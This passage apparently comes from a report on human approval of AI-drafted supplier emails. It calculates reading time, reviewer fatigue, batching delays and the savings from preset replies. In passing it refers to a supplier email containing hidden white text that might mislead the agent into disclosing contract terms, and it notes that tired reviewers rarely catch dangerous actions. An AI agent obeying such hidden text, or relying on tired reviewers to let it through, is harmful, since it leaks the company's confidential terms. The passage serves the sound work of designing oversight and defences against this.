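At Brysbaert's average reading speed, a reviewer can read about 119 words in 30 seconds. That is enough time for a short draft and its address line, but not for the thread, where the reviewer would learn whether the supplier had asked for the contract terms. Reading another 300 words of thread takes about 76 seconds. This raises the daily review time to nearly six hours, so the company might gain little by having the assistant write the replies.

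Many reviewers would probably go faster instead. At about eight seconds per decision, as in Yan's study, they would finish the whole queue in 27 minutes but could read only about 31 words of each draft. They would also reach the fiftieth draft within seven minutes. In Anthropic's test, people who had answered that many prompts refused only about 5% of dangerous commands. If email reviewers tire in the same way, they would already be that tired for the last three-quarters of the day's drafts.

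Splitting the work into two sessions might help the reviewer's attention recover, but it makes suppliers wait. At 30 seconds a draft, each session of 100 drafts lasts 50 minutes. A request that arrives just after the morning session waits until the afternoon session, then up to 50 minutes more. Asking for approval only when a message has outside recipients, as Google's setting allows, would hardly shorten the queue, because the inbox exists to answer suppliers.

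Preset replies make a bigger difference. If 150 of the 200 messages are simple delivery confirmations, the agent can answer them with fixed wording and no review. The reviewer can then spend 106 seconds on each of the remaining 50 drafts, enough to read the draft and 300 words of the thread. That takes about 88 minutes in total, less than it took to skim all 200. The figure of 150 is invented, and a company with more complicated correspondence would save less time. The timber supplier's email would probably be among the 150, since it asks only whether the company can take delivery on the 14th. The white text might still mislead the agent, but the fixed reply would have no place for the contract terms.
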